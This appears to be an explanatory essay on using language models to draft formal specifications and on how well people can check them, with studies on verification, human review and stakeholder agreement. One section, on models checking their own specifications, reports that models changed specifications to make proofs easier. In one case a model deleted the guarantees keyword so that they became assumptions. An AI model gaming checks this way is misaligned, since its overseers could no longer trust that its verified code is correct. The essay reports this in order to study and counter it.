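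Translating a requirement into logic several times independently can reveal ambiguity. Hall and Eiers had Claude formalise each of 64 dialysis requirements five times, with some randomness, and used a solver to check whether the formulas were equivalent. For 12 requirements, they were not all equivalent. In their example, the dialysis fluid has to stay between 33 °C and 40 °C, and the formulas differ on whether exactly 33 °C or 40 °C is acceptable. Claude then rewrote the 12 requirements until its formulas agreed. The new wording was clearer, but Claude might have chosen the wrong limits. It would be safer to ask a clinician whether 33 °C is acceptable before the rewrite.

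Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because models tend to make the same mistakes. If three models each independently misread a sentence 10% of the time, all three misread it in one case in a thousand. If they have all learned the same habit, all three could misread it in one case in ten. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models did so more often. In one set of results, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

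Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, give an example from Ansible, a language for managing remote computers. They asked six models to copy a file between two locations, both meant to be on the remote computer. All six models wrote code that copied the file from the controlling computer instead, so comparing their answers would not have revealed that the request was ambiguous.

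### Which errors each check can find

Each check can find some kinds of mis-captured requirement and not others.

| Check | Errors it can find | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Known-good cases | Inventions, omitted conditions and wrong readings that make a rule too strict | Weakened rules and omitted demands |
| Altered cases | Weakened rules, omitted demands and wrong readings that make a rule too loose | Inventions that only make a rule stricter |
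| Consistency and realisability | An invention, omission or wrong reading that makes rules clash | Any error that leaves the rules compatible, including most weakening |
| Vacuity and violatability | A rule so weak that nothing can break it, or a wrong reading or invented condition that makes the trigger impossible | A rule that forbids something, but the wrong thing |
| Back-translation | Omissions, inventions, weakening and clear misreadings of the source text | A wrong reading that the text allows, and anything the text leaves out |
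| Several formalisations | Wrong readings of ambiguous text, and one model's slips | Errors that all the models share |

None of these checks reliably finds a false assumption about the environment unless it contradicts another assumption. The Warsaw braking rule was consistent and applied on every landing, and an accurate back-translation would have matched what its designers wanted. A known-good case could have exposed the problem if someone had included a landing in which the brakes worked with only one leg down. Records of real operation are therefore a better source of cases than a language model that shares the designers' assumptions.

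### "Verified but Vacuous"

Developers often report how many programs a verifier accepted without reporting what it verified. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) examined this practice using a 2025 method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each HumanEval problem, and the verifier accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs (99.1%). Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition (a statement of what must be true of the output), 3.4% had one that did not refer to a named definition in the specification, and 1.9% had one that did.

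The specifications outside the 1.9% were not necessarily empty. Vempaty and colleagues explain that a postcondition such as "the result is twice the input" can be useful without referring to a named definition, and that a named definition may be true of every output. The 94.7% is more informative. For those programs, the verifier established facts such as that the program eventually stops, but no general property of its answer. Most of these programs still passed HumanEval's basic tests, as did about 93% of all attempts.

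The prompt is a plausible reason for the gap. Its worked example has no postcondition and lists expected results as runtime checks, which Dafny assumes will succeed instead of proving that they do. On two other sets of problems, the share of accepted programs with a tied postcondition was similar, at 2.7% and 2.3%, which also points to the prompt. But the researchers did not test other prompts, so it is unclear how much of the gap the prompt explains. *Path2Spec* (2026) reports the same problem with an earlier tool, SpecGen, where a large fraction of the verified specifications had no postcondition or only the statement "true".

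Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects any program whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. Even so, 124 of its 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed on another. These failures could be due to inadequate specifications, faults in the translation from Dafny to Rust, or mistakes in the tests.

The hidden tests may also miss faulty programs. *SWE-Proof* (2026) found that about a quarter of software patches that passed every hidden test were still flawed. Vempaty and colleagues applied stricter checks to the 1,316 programs in the second set that had passed the tests. The checks included running the postcondition on right and wrong outputs, much as in Lahiri's method. Only 535 of the programs (41%) passed.

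### When a model checks its own specification

Models sometimes change a specification to make a proof easier. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) reports that this was the most common way they cheated when writing proofs. In one example, a model deleted the keyword that introduces a program's guarantees, which turned them into assumptions and left almost nothing to prove. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) therefore requires the model to return the specification unchanged, which a program can enforce by comparing the two versions. But if the same model also wrote the specification, there is no trusted version to compare it with.

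A specification can also go wrong because its author has seen the code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models 903 faulty programs and the requirements they were supposed to meet, without telling the models that the code was wrong. A good specification describes what the program should do, so verification should fail on these programs. The researchers could classify the specification as faithful for only about a quarter of them.

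Across the three models, 185 specifications, or about 7%, let a faulty program pass verification. The researchers classified 74 of them as too weak to expose the fault and 111 as "misled", because they described the faulty behaviour as correct. For GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, 6 were too weak and 27 were misled. Its specifications were also the hardest to classify, so the true numbers could be higher. A misled specification is especially hard to catch because it may be detailed, consistent and non-vacuous.

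Models are unreliable judges of their own specifications too. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex judge specifications it had written, it approved 49 of the 191 that test cases had shown to be wrong. Another model might have missed as many, so this result alone does not show favouritism, but *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites research in which models favoured their own output. Favouritism is probably less of a risk when the judge has to produce a proof. In the study by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 proved that 11% of its own specifications accepted all their correct cases, while Gemini proved this for 15% of the same specifications.

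These results favour separate authors for the specification and the code. But when Wang and colleagues tested the models on correct programs, the models wrote specifications that passed verification only 9% of the time without the code, compared with 23% when they saw only the code. Verification requires details such as what stays true each time a loop repeats, which nobody can write without seeing the loop. Asking a model to think about the requirement first and look at the code afterwards made almost no difference on faulty programs. It would make more sense for one model to write the conditions on inputs and outputs from the requirement alone. An engineer could then lock those conditions, and another model could write the code and the details of the proof.

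Councilman and colleagues similarly keep the specification separate from the code. The user confirms a specification in simple, restricted English, and a model writes the code from the original request. In their tests, which did not use a language model to write the specifications, the verifier rejected 92% of the incorrect programs. It wrongly accepted some programs that copied a file from the wrong computer, because it allowed for the possibility that the file there had the right contents. The verifier reports such assumptions, so a user who understands the report could still reject the program.

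## How well people can check a specification written for them

Nearly every way of writing a specification with a language model ends with a person who looks at a formula, an English version of it or a set of cases and says "yes, that is what I meant". The value of that approval depends mostly on how often the same person would approve a wrong specification. Suppose that a share p of the drafts is correct, and that a reviewer approves a correct draft with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. The chance that an approved draft is correct is then:

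pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose 80% of the drafts are correct, and the reviewer approves 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. An approved draft then has about an 86% chance of being correct. If the reviewer approved only 10% of the wrong ones, that chance would be 97%. If the reviewer approved correct and wrong drafts at the same rate, it would stay at 80%.

Agarwal and colleagues published enough figures to do this calculation for a language model. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 310 of the 336 correct ones and 49 wrong ones. So 86% of the specifications it approved were correct, compared with 64% of all those it judged. Comparable figures for people are harder to find, and the existing experiments are not encouraging.

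### The capture-the-flag experiment

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested researchers' frequent claim that people can easily interpret formal specifications. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, none of which had tested it on people.

The researchers recruited 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 cases, drawn at random from a set of 60. Each case paired a map of a capture-the-flag game on a grid with a specification of the moves the blue team could make. To win, blue had to reach a flag, bring it home and stay clear of the red players, who never moved. The specifications were in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL that deals with measured quantities, such as distance, and explicit time windows. Participants chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins, some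 plan that meets it loses, or no plan can meet it. The researchers paid them extra for each correct answer.

An invented rule shows why this is difficult:

F[0,30] flag ∧ F[0,30] home

The specification requires the robot to be at the flag at least once and at home at least once in the first 30 steps, in either order. A robot that fetches the flag and carries it home meets this requirement and wins. A robot that starts at home, walks to the flag and stays there also meets it, but loses. Finding one winning plan that satisfies the specification is therefore very weak evidence that the specification is correct, but finding one losing plan that satisfies it is enough to reject it.

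Participants answered 45% of the cases correctly on average, compared with the 33% expected from guessing randomly among three answers. But half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" could have expected to get about 50% right.

Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly but usually misjudged those that allowed a loss. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suspect that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the formula above, b was high for the errors that matter most in safety work.

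The researchers showed participants the specifications as raw formulas, indented English text with a phrase for each symbol, and decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main obstacle. Participants struggled to work out everything that a rule permits, which is just as hard in English.

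Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. On average, people were more confident when they were right, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Those who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher (the correlation was 0.28) but were very confident whether they were right or wrong. A project that double-checks only the cases its reviewers are unsure about would miss many of the errors.

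### Making reviewers show their work

The same laboratory tried to improve on this result in *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024). In a similar game, 55 people each judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. A control group simply answered, while two other groups first had to draw routes on the map. To call a specification valid, they had to draw three routes that obeyed it and won. To call it invalid, they had to draw one that obeyed it and lost. For one of these two groups, software rejected any route that broke the specification.

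The control group scored 62%, and the groups that drew routes scored 66% and 67%; guessing would score 50%. The differences between the groups were not statistically reliable, even though drawing took about twice as long (36 and 40 minutes, against 20). The researchers excluded eight people who had stopped trying, which is reasonable in an experiment, but tired reviewers in a real project still approve specifications.

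Without the software check, 34% of the routes broke the specification they were supposed to obey. When a specification allowed a loss, the routes drawn by participants who judged it wrongly obeyed it more often than the routes drawn by those who judged it correctly. Some participants had apparently drawn three winning routes that obeyed the specification and taken them as proof that it guaranteed a win. Others correctly rejected the specification, but because of a losing route that it forbade.

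One participant described a better approach of imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get tagged. If it had no way to get tagged, the participant only had to check whether it could reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest, but have not tried, training reviewers to look for such cases and testing whether lawyers, compliance officers or forensic accountants do better than logicians, since those professions involve finding behaviour that obeys the rules but defeats their purpose.

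### From a grid game to a hospital ward

These participants had learned the game a few minutes earlier, while a nurse who reviews a rule for a drug pump has years of experience and can remember a night when stopping the pump was dangerous. The nurse also has more to lose than a small bonus. The question in the game was unusually demanding, because participants had to work out every consequence of a rule on a particular map. Siu and colleagues decline to apply their percentages to real reviews.

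In other respects the game was easier than real work. The winning conditions were short and explicit, only the blue team moved, and the specifications in the first experiment had at most 49 symbols. A nurse's idea of "safe" is much vaguer than "reach the flag and avoid red". Hurley and colleagues argue that people who can't validate a specification against such a simple goal will probably do worse with a difficult one.

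Knowing the field may even make people somewhat worse at checking a specification. Siu and colleagues describe experiments by Vinter and others with computer scientists trained in Z, a specification language. When a specification referred to things in the real world, the participants tended to reason informally about those things instead of following the logic. An experienced nurse may similarly read a rule about air in the line and mentally add the noradrenaline exception, because no sensible pump would lack it. Expertise should help a great deal with judging whether a described event is acceptable, but there is little reason to think it helps people notice what a formula omits.

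The proportion of valid specifications also affects how accurate reviewers appear. In the first game, half were valid. If 80% of the drafts in a project are correct, a reviewer who approves everything is right 80% of the time but catches no errors. A project should therefore measure how many wrong drafts its reviewers reject, not just their overall accuracy.

### What trained people misread

People trained in temporal logic make fewer mistakes with it but still make many. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying misconceptions about linear temporal logic (LTL) after attending a talk in which a roboticist made an error while introducing it. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, though many in the audience knew some LTL. The team then ran four rounds of tests over two years. The first round collected likely misconceptions from 90 students, and the later rounds tested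 for them in 57 students, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a formula into English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |
| Writing a formula from English | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |

Reading was much easier than writing, which is a reason to let a model draft formulas and have trained people review them. But these were short formulas about three coloured lights or a toy locomotive, and the researchers still got about one in seven wrong. People can also translate a formula correctly into English while misunderstanding it. Someone who translates "red U green" as "red is on until green is on" has only replaced the symbol with a word, and may still be wrong about what the formula requires.

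Five of the misconceptions that Greenman and colleagues identified would affect rules for the level crossing, the pump and the autopilot as follows:

| Formula | What the reader believes | What the formula requires |
|---|---|---|
| pullup U standby | The pull-up stops when the pilot takes control | The pull-up may continue after the pilot takes control |
| down U cleared | The barrier may stay down for ever if the train never clears | The train must clear at some point |
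| air → alarm | The rule applies at every step | The rule applies only at the first step |
| G(air → alarm) | The alarm sounds one step after the sensor detects air | The alarm sounds at the same step |
| F G safe | Once the system is safe, it stays safe | The system may become unsafe again several times before it settles |

About half of the 57 students, and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud, made the error in the second row, as did two of the researchers. The first row shows how ordinary English encourages such errors. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose motor "is always on until it reaches the destination". Most people would expect the motor to switch off on arrival, but U allows it to stay on. An engineer with this misconception could approve the autopilot formula, believing that it returns control to the pilot.

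### Explanations written by the same model

A fluent explanation might help where a symbol-by-symbol translation did not. In *Augmenting, Not Replacing*, Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025) taught students LTL and then had them interpret formulas, some with descriptions written by a language model. They used what they learned in the classroom to improve the prompt that generates the descriptions, then assessed the quality of the new descriptions. A follow-up by Kung, Punuru and colleagues (2026), *Structured Interactions with LLMs to Support LTL*, studied how students use a model's explanations while translating formulas into English.

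These studies are about understanding a formula, but a stakeholder has to notice when a formula departs from the requirement. An explanation can make that harder if the same model wrote both the formula and the explanation. Because the model was given the requirement, it may describe the intended rule instead of the formula it wrote.

The override rule is commonly mistranslated as G(¬e → permitted), which fails to forbid an override in state e. The model might explain this formula as "The operator can override at any time except in state e, when the system blocks it." That explanation matches the requirement but misdescribes the formula. A stakeholder who can't read the formula will compare the explanation with the requirement, find that they agree, and approve without having checked the formula.

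Newcomb and Ochoa asked their models to explain each formula by linking parts of the requirement to parts of the formula, so that people without training could check it. This is better than a free-form summary because a reader can ask which symbols should block the override. But the model still writes both the formula and the links, and it can link "except in state e" to "¬e" without mentioning that the formula requires nothing when e is true.

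The risk is much smaller if the explanation depends only on the formula, as it does in *claimcheck* and in rule-based translation. Newcomb and Ochoa also discuss ltl2timeline, which turns a formula into a timeline. A program can also generate a trace that the formula allows, in which the system permits an override in state e. Someone who knows why overrides are dangerous in that state can reject the trace without knowing formal logic.

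### Approving a plausible draft

Over-reliance means accepting a machine's work more readily than its quality justifies. In the Hannover study, participants with more experience reported more errors in GPT-4o's revisions, which may mean that the others missed some. Prasad, Austen and colleagues at Brown University ran a more direct test in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. They gave people several candidate specifications to choose from, as a chatbot might.

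Some of their tasks used regular expressions, which are patterns that define which pieces of text a program accepts. In one task, participants needed a pattern for valid calendar dates and were shown four candidates that an AI model had helped generate. None was correct. Participants could give that answer, but only 13 of 50 did, while 5 were unsure and 32 chose a wrong pattern. The most popular choice, with 19 votes, accepts 31 April and rejects 31 January. These errors are easy to spot from a single example but hard to see in the pattern itself, which is a long string of digits and brackets. Of the 50 participants, 13 used regular expressions regularly, and none of them solved both this task and the other hard one.

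People may have trusted the patterns because a machine had written them, or they may have found them too tedious to read and assumed that one of the four had to be right. This result doesn't show which explanation is correct. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same drafts and telling half the participants that a colleague had written them. The answer makes little difference to the safety of the specification, since reviewers approve the faulty draft either way. Siu and colleagues had suggested asking people which of several specifications is valid, to avoid the bias towards saying yes to a single one. The dates task suggests that this is not enough if people must still read the specifications.

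### Judging cases instead of formulas

Prasad and colleagues asked two further groups of 50 participants to judge concrete examples, such as a particular date. Their tool, PICK, eliminated the candidates that conflicted with the answers. Only one group could also see the candidates. The researchers repeated the experiment with policies that control who may read or change a document. The table shows how many participants reached the right result in each task.

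| Task | Chose from a list | Judged examples, list visible | Judged examples, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with "b" in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times on a 24-hour clock | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates (no candidate correct) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Names of variables | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Access to accounts | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Access to student grades | 46% | 68% | 66% |
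| Access to servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Judging examples produced better results in every row. The difference was statistically reliable for both groups in the tasks about even positions, dates and accounts, and for one of the two groups in the tasks about times and grades. Seeing the candidates made no reliable difference, although 44 of the 50 people in each group rated it as useful or potentially useful. As with the English text in the capture-the-flag game, people's preferences poorly predicted what improved their accuracy.

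Participants who judged examples also failed differently. In the access tasks, they were two to four times as likely to end up rejecting every policy as those who chose from the list. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs confirming. But a reviewer who ends up with no policy knows that something is wrong, while one who picks a slightly wrong policy may not notice the error before an intruder finds it.

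Fifty people with no assumed knowledge of linear temporal logic (LTL) used PICK to choose formulas for three requirements about coloured lights by judging traces. They reached the right formula 56% of the time. In two earlier studies, people trained in LTL wrote formulas for the same requirements and got 43% and 44% right. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained people, because they had to write a formula from scratch, while PICK always had a correct one among its candidates. It does show that people can help select a formula they cannot read, but a 56% success rate is far too low for a safety rule.

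People misjudge examples too. In early trials, PICK dropped a candidate after one conflicting answer, and many participants eliminated every candidate, so the researchers raised the threshold to two. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) consider labelled examples too prone to error and, in *Choose, Don't Label*, propose multiple-choice questions instead. The user picks from a few descriptions of how the program might behave. For a pump, the options might be "stop", "keep running and sound the alarm" and "switch to the spare pump".

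### Expectations, near misses and planted errors

Reviewers could write down what should happen in a few important cases before they see the draft. They could then compare the draft with answers that the model's wording had not influenced. PICK does part of this by keeping a user's earlier judgements and applying them to any new candidates. Prasad and colleagues found this very useful but did not test it separately. The drawback is that people make more mistakes when they supply an answer than when they judge one, as participants did in the study by Fakhoury and colleagues. Hurley and colleagues also point to research on AI advice in which people relied on the advice more appropriately when they had to engage with it, but disliked having to.

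Another untested idea is to show reviewers the behaviour that only just satisfies a rule. STL can assign each route a margin. If a robot must stay more than one square away from every red player, and d(t) is its distance from the nearest one at step t, the margin is:

margin = smallest value of d(t) − 1 over all steps t

A route that never comes closer than four squares has a margin of 3, and one that passes at 1.1 squares has a margin of 0.1. Hurley and colleagues suggest generating a varied set of routes with small margins, because these are likely to include the ones a person would object to. This would help with limits that are set too loosely, but it might not reveal the robot that walks to the flag and stays there, because that robot satisfies its rule by a wide margin.

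People also review a specification better when there is less of it. Lahiri notes that one well-chosen invariant, a condition that a software component must always meet, can replace hundreds of specifications for its individual functions. A clinician might carefully check a single rule about a pump's maximum dose per hour, but would not check the two-hundredth rule about its internal messages with the same care.

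None of these designs tells a project how many errors its own reviewers miss. Planting errors can. Someone inserts k known errors into the specification without telling the reviewers, who find j of them along with r real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the estimated number of real errors is:

r × k / j

If reviewers find 6 of 10 planted errors and 9 real ones, the estimated total is 9 × 10 / 6 = 15 real errors, of which 6 remain undetected. But with only ten planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 26% to 88%, which would put the total between 10 and 34. To narrow this range, a project would need to plant more errors or combine the results of several reviews, and it must remove every planted error afterwards.

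The planted errors should resemble those that models and people make, because a missing bracket is much easier to spot than a missing exception. The 256 altered dialysis requirements by Hall and Eiers, based on incident reports, would be a good source. Another would be the method in *Eventually, Understanding*. Prasad and colleagues rewrite a correct formula to express a known misconception, for example by leaving out the part that switches the robot's motor off, and use the results as wrong answers in an online LTL course. Capture-the-flag participants were in effect looking for planted errors too. Giving nurses and engineers the same test with rules from their own work would show whether they do any better.

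## Drawing one specification from people who disagree

A specification drawn from one person can be judged by whether it matches what that person meant. When several stakeholders want different things, two of them can read the same draft correctly and still disagree about whether to approve it. Someone then has to find out what they disagree about and decide what the system should do.

### Words, facts and values

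Some disagreements are only verbal. Suppose a patient asks for a drug pump that is "quiet at night" and a nurse objects, thinking the patient wants the volume turned down. The patient actually wants fewer trivial alarms. When someone asks them about a particular alarm, they turn out to want the same rule.

Other disagreements come from different beliefs about facts. The pump's engineer may expect false alarms to be rare and so refuse to delay any alarm, while the nurse counted nine false alarms last night. A week of alarm records could settle this.

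More data won't resolve a conflict of values or risk tolerance, because people can accept the same facts and still disagree. Suppose everyone agrees that a 30-second delay would prevent dozens of false alarms a week and make one real alarm dangerously late every ten years. A patient who can't sleep might accept the delay, while a family that has lost someone to a late alarm might not.

An interviewer, human or model, can often find the source of a disagreement by asking everyone what would happen in the same case and whether that would be acceptable. If the answers match, the conflict was about wording. If people predict different events, they need evidence. If they predict the same events but judge them differently, someone with the authority has to choose. A model that merges everyone's statements into one tactful sentence skips this step and leaves the choice to whoever interprets the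 sentence later.

### Averaging, voting and bargaining

In an invented example, a chemical plant's operator, the town council and the plant's neighbours have to agree on a limit for serious leaks. The operator and the council would accept 10 per 100,000 years, but the neighbours would accept only 1.

A majority vote sets the limit at 10. *Deep mechanism design* warns that simple majority rule can disenfranchise people with legitimate minority views, and here the minority is also the group most exposed to a leak.

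Averaging the three limits gives (10 + 10 + 1) / 3 = 7, which nobody proposed. The result also depends on the units. If the engineers write the same limits as the average time between leaks, they get 10,000, 10,000 and 100,000 years. The average is then 40,000 years, or 2.5 leaks per 100,000 years, which is almost three times as strict as 7.

Bargaining theory asks how much each party gains from an agreement compared with having none. In the mathematician John Nash's solution, the parties choose the option with the largest product of gains:

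choose the limit that maximises g₁ × g₂ × g₃

Suppose the plant cannot open without an agreement, and the parties score their gains as follows:

| Party | Gain if the limit is 10 | Gain if the limit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 9 | 5 |
| Council | 6 | 5 |
| Neighbours | 1 | 5 |
| Product | 54 | 125 |
| Sum | 16 | 15 |

Nash's solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains, sets the limit at 1. Maximizing the sum of the gains sets it at 10. So three parties whose wishes stay the same can end up with a limit of 10, 7, 2.5 or 1, depending on the procedure.

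Bargaining helps the neighbours here only because the operator needs the agreement. If the operator could build elsewhere for a gain of 4, its gains from this agreement would fall to 5 and 1. The products would then be 30 and 25, and the limit would be 10 again. Bargaining gives more to a party that has a good alternative, which is realistic but a poor reason to expose the neighbours to more risk.

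Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that adding scores assumes one person's strength of preference can be weighed against another's, and that people may gain by exaggerating. If the neighbours claimed a gain of 7 from the stricter limit instead of 5, the sum would favour that limit by 17 to 16. Rankings limit such exaggeration but hide how much each party has at stake.

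No calculation can show which procedure is fair. A project team can at least choose one before anyone knows which limit it will produce, then try the others to see whether they produce a different limit.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, treats this as an open research problem. In the May 2026 programme thesis *Safeguarded AI*, programme director Nora Ammann describes a strand, TA1.4, on fitting verified AI into society. Part of the strand concerns ways for diverse groups to deliberate over acceptable risks, and bargaining methods that work with incomplete information about people's preferences. The aim is a specification close to what the affected public "would endorse on reflection". That is harder to measure than a vote because nobody can directly observe what people would think after more reflection.

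ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists six funded teams in this strand. Markus Brill of the University of Warwick is studying how to combine safety preferences using social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads a project on specifications that come from public deliberation.

### Rules with "when", "then" and "unless"

Lawyers, ethicists and clinicians also want rules about consent, privacy and respect, and these rules can conflict without any of them noticing. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and Getir Yaman, 2024) presents a method for finding such conflicts among social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules.

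The experts start from general principles, such as autonomy, and work out what each means for the system's capabilities. They write the results as rules with a trigger, a response and any exceptions. One rule for DAISY, a robot that helps to assess patients in an emergency department, is:

`when MeetingUser then ExaminingPatient within 30 minutes unless patientStressed`

An automated reasoner can check such rules for conflicts, but it treats each name as an arbitrary label and has no information that a door cannot open and close at the same moment. GPT-4 therefore suggests relations between the names, such as "contradicts", "implies" or "happens before", and must give a reason before each verdict. A program removes suggestions that contradict one another, and the experts accept or reject the rest. The reasoner then checks the rules together with the accepted relations.

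Feng and colleagues give this example of a conflict:

`when BatteryLow then MuteNotifications`

`when BatteryLow then SendUserWarning`

If the battery runs low at 2 a.m. and the two responses are unrelated, the system can do both and satisfy both rules. GPT-4 suggested that the responses contradict each other, because a muted system can't deliver a warning. In this language, a response without a time limit has to happen at the same moment as its trigger. So once the experts accept the contradiction, the system breaks at least one rule whenever the battery runs low, and the reasoner reports the conflict.

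One repair is to add "within 1 minute" to the first rule, so that the system can send the warning and then go silent. This works if the purpose of muting notifications was to save power. If it was to let the user sleep, the warning still wakes them, and the stakeholders have to decide whether the warning or the sleep matters more. If "mute" only turns off the sound while the warning appears on a screen, GPT-4's relation is false and the rules don't conflict.

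Rules can also be compatible when they shouldn't be. Another DAISY rule protects patients of a particular religion:

`when MeetingUser and patientXReligion then not ExaminingPatient unless userDirectsOtherwise unless medicalEmergency`

The rule forbidding an examination appears to clash with the rule about examining patients within 30 minutes, but because it has no time limit, it applies only at the moment of meeting. A robot that waits one minute and then examines the patient satisfies both rules, which is surely not what the rule's writers wanted. If someone enters the unwanted examination as a "concern", the reasoner checks whether the rules allow it and can expose the problem.

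Feng and colleagues tried the method on existing rules for nine systems, including a forest-protection robot and a driver-attention monitor. GPT-4 suggested 103 relations, and the reviewers, who included an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, judged 53 of them correct. Reviewing each system's relations took 4 to 30 minutes. With the correct relations added, the reasoner found 13 problems that earlier checks had missed: six rules that always led to a conflict when triggered, and seven redundant rules. Nine of the 13 were in DAISY's rules, so the benefit varied widely between systems.

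Human review is essential because almost half of the relations were wrong. A false "contradicts" might lead someone to weaken a good rule to resolve a conflict that doesn't exist. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes. The reviewers were co-authors of the paper, although they had not helped develop the method.

In a second experiment, a lawyer and a doctor wrote 57 rules for Casper, a robot that helps people with dementia, and checked them by hand. The rules contained 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. A philosopher and a psychologist who used the full method on the same robot ended up with 26 rules and no remaining conflicts or redundancies, but the automated checks and repairs at least doubled the time. The comparison is rough because different people wrote the two sets, but the first set shows that two people working together can introduce many conflicts without noticing them.

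### Public input into the rules for AI models

Companies that train language models write specifications in ordinary language for how the models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. A model has to interpret these documents, and they affect far more people than could attend a workshop. Three projects from before 2025 tried different ways to involve the public.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and region, what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Participants voted on one another's statements on the online platform Polis and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates and unusable ones.

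Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and scored each statement by its group-aware consensus:

consensus = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

Suppose two-thirds of the participants are in group 1 and the rest are in group 2. If 90% of group 1 but only 20% of group 2 support a statement, it has 67% support overall, but its consensus score is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The cut-off was about 0.72, so a statement needed strong support from both groups.

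*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". This is partly fair. The score protects a minority that votes differently enough to form its own group, but people with an unusual need who are spread across both groups have little influence in either. They depend on the goodwill of others, which they sometimes get. For example, the public constitution included a principle about adapting to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's constitution lacked.

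Researchers combined similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions, without using a language model for either step. Anthropic then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own constitution. The two models performed about equally well on language and mathematics, and the public version showed less social bias in all nine categories of one test. The researchers had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) also points out. They also left the model to handle conflicts between principles. In a safety specification, this would leave the model to decide whether to give the warning or stay silent.

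Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, gave a model a much larger role. They recruited 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked a difficult request to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. GPT-4 interviewed them about what the chatbot should consider. If someone began with a slogan, GPT-4 asked what they had paid attention to when making a similar choice themselves. It then drafted a "values card", which the person could edit.

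GPT-4 also wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether each person had become wiser. These judgements linked 85 values into a "moral graph". Google's web-page ranking method, PageRank, then gave more weight to values that people judged wiser than other highly ranked values. In the abortion case, the value that women with relevant experience mentioned most often rose in the ranking as more people took part, although nobody had labelled those women as experts. This might be useful to safety engineers, who don't always know in advance which stakeholders have the important knowledge.

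Klingefjord and colleagues argue that many value conflicts are illusory, because people may be repeating slogans or thinking of different situations. In other cases, both sides may accept a third value that balances their concerns. In about 4% of cases no such value existed, so the graph made no recommendation and left the choice to the model. That is acceptable for a chatbot, but a safety specification can't leave its hardest cases unresolved.

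The third project, the Habermas Machine from Google DeepMind, helps small groups to write a shared statement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who studied how people reach agreement through reasoned discussion. The process has five steps:

1. About five people each write a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
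2. One model drafts many possible group statements.
3. Another model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks the best ones from these predictions.
4. The people rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The models produce revised statements, and the people rank those too.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a randomly chosen participant who could earn a bonus for writing the preferred one. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. In other experiments, participants preferred the revised statement over the first version 64% to 68% of the time.

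OpenAI's more recent work uses a model to propose changes to the rules. The company had funded ten teams in 2023 to design ways for the public to take part, and it supported the moral graph project. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of the teams and found that they shared several largely unspoken assumptions. Moats and Ganguly encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

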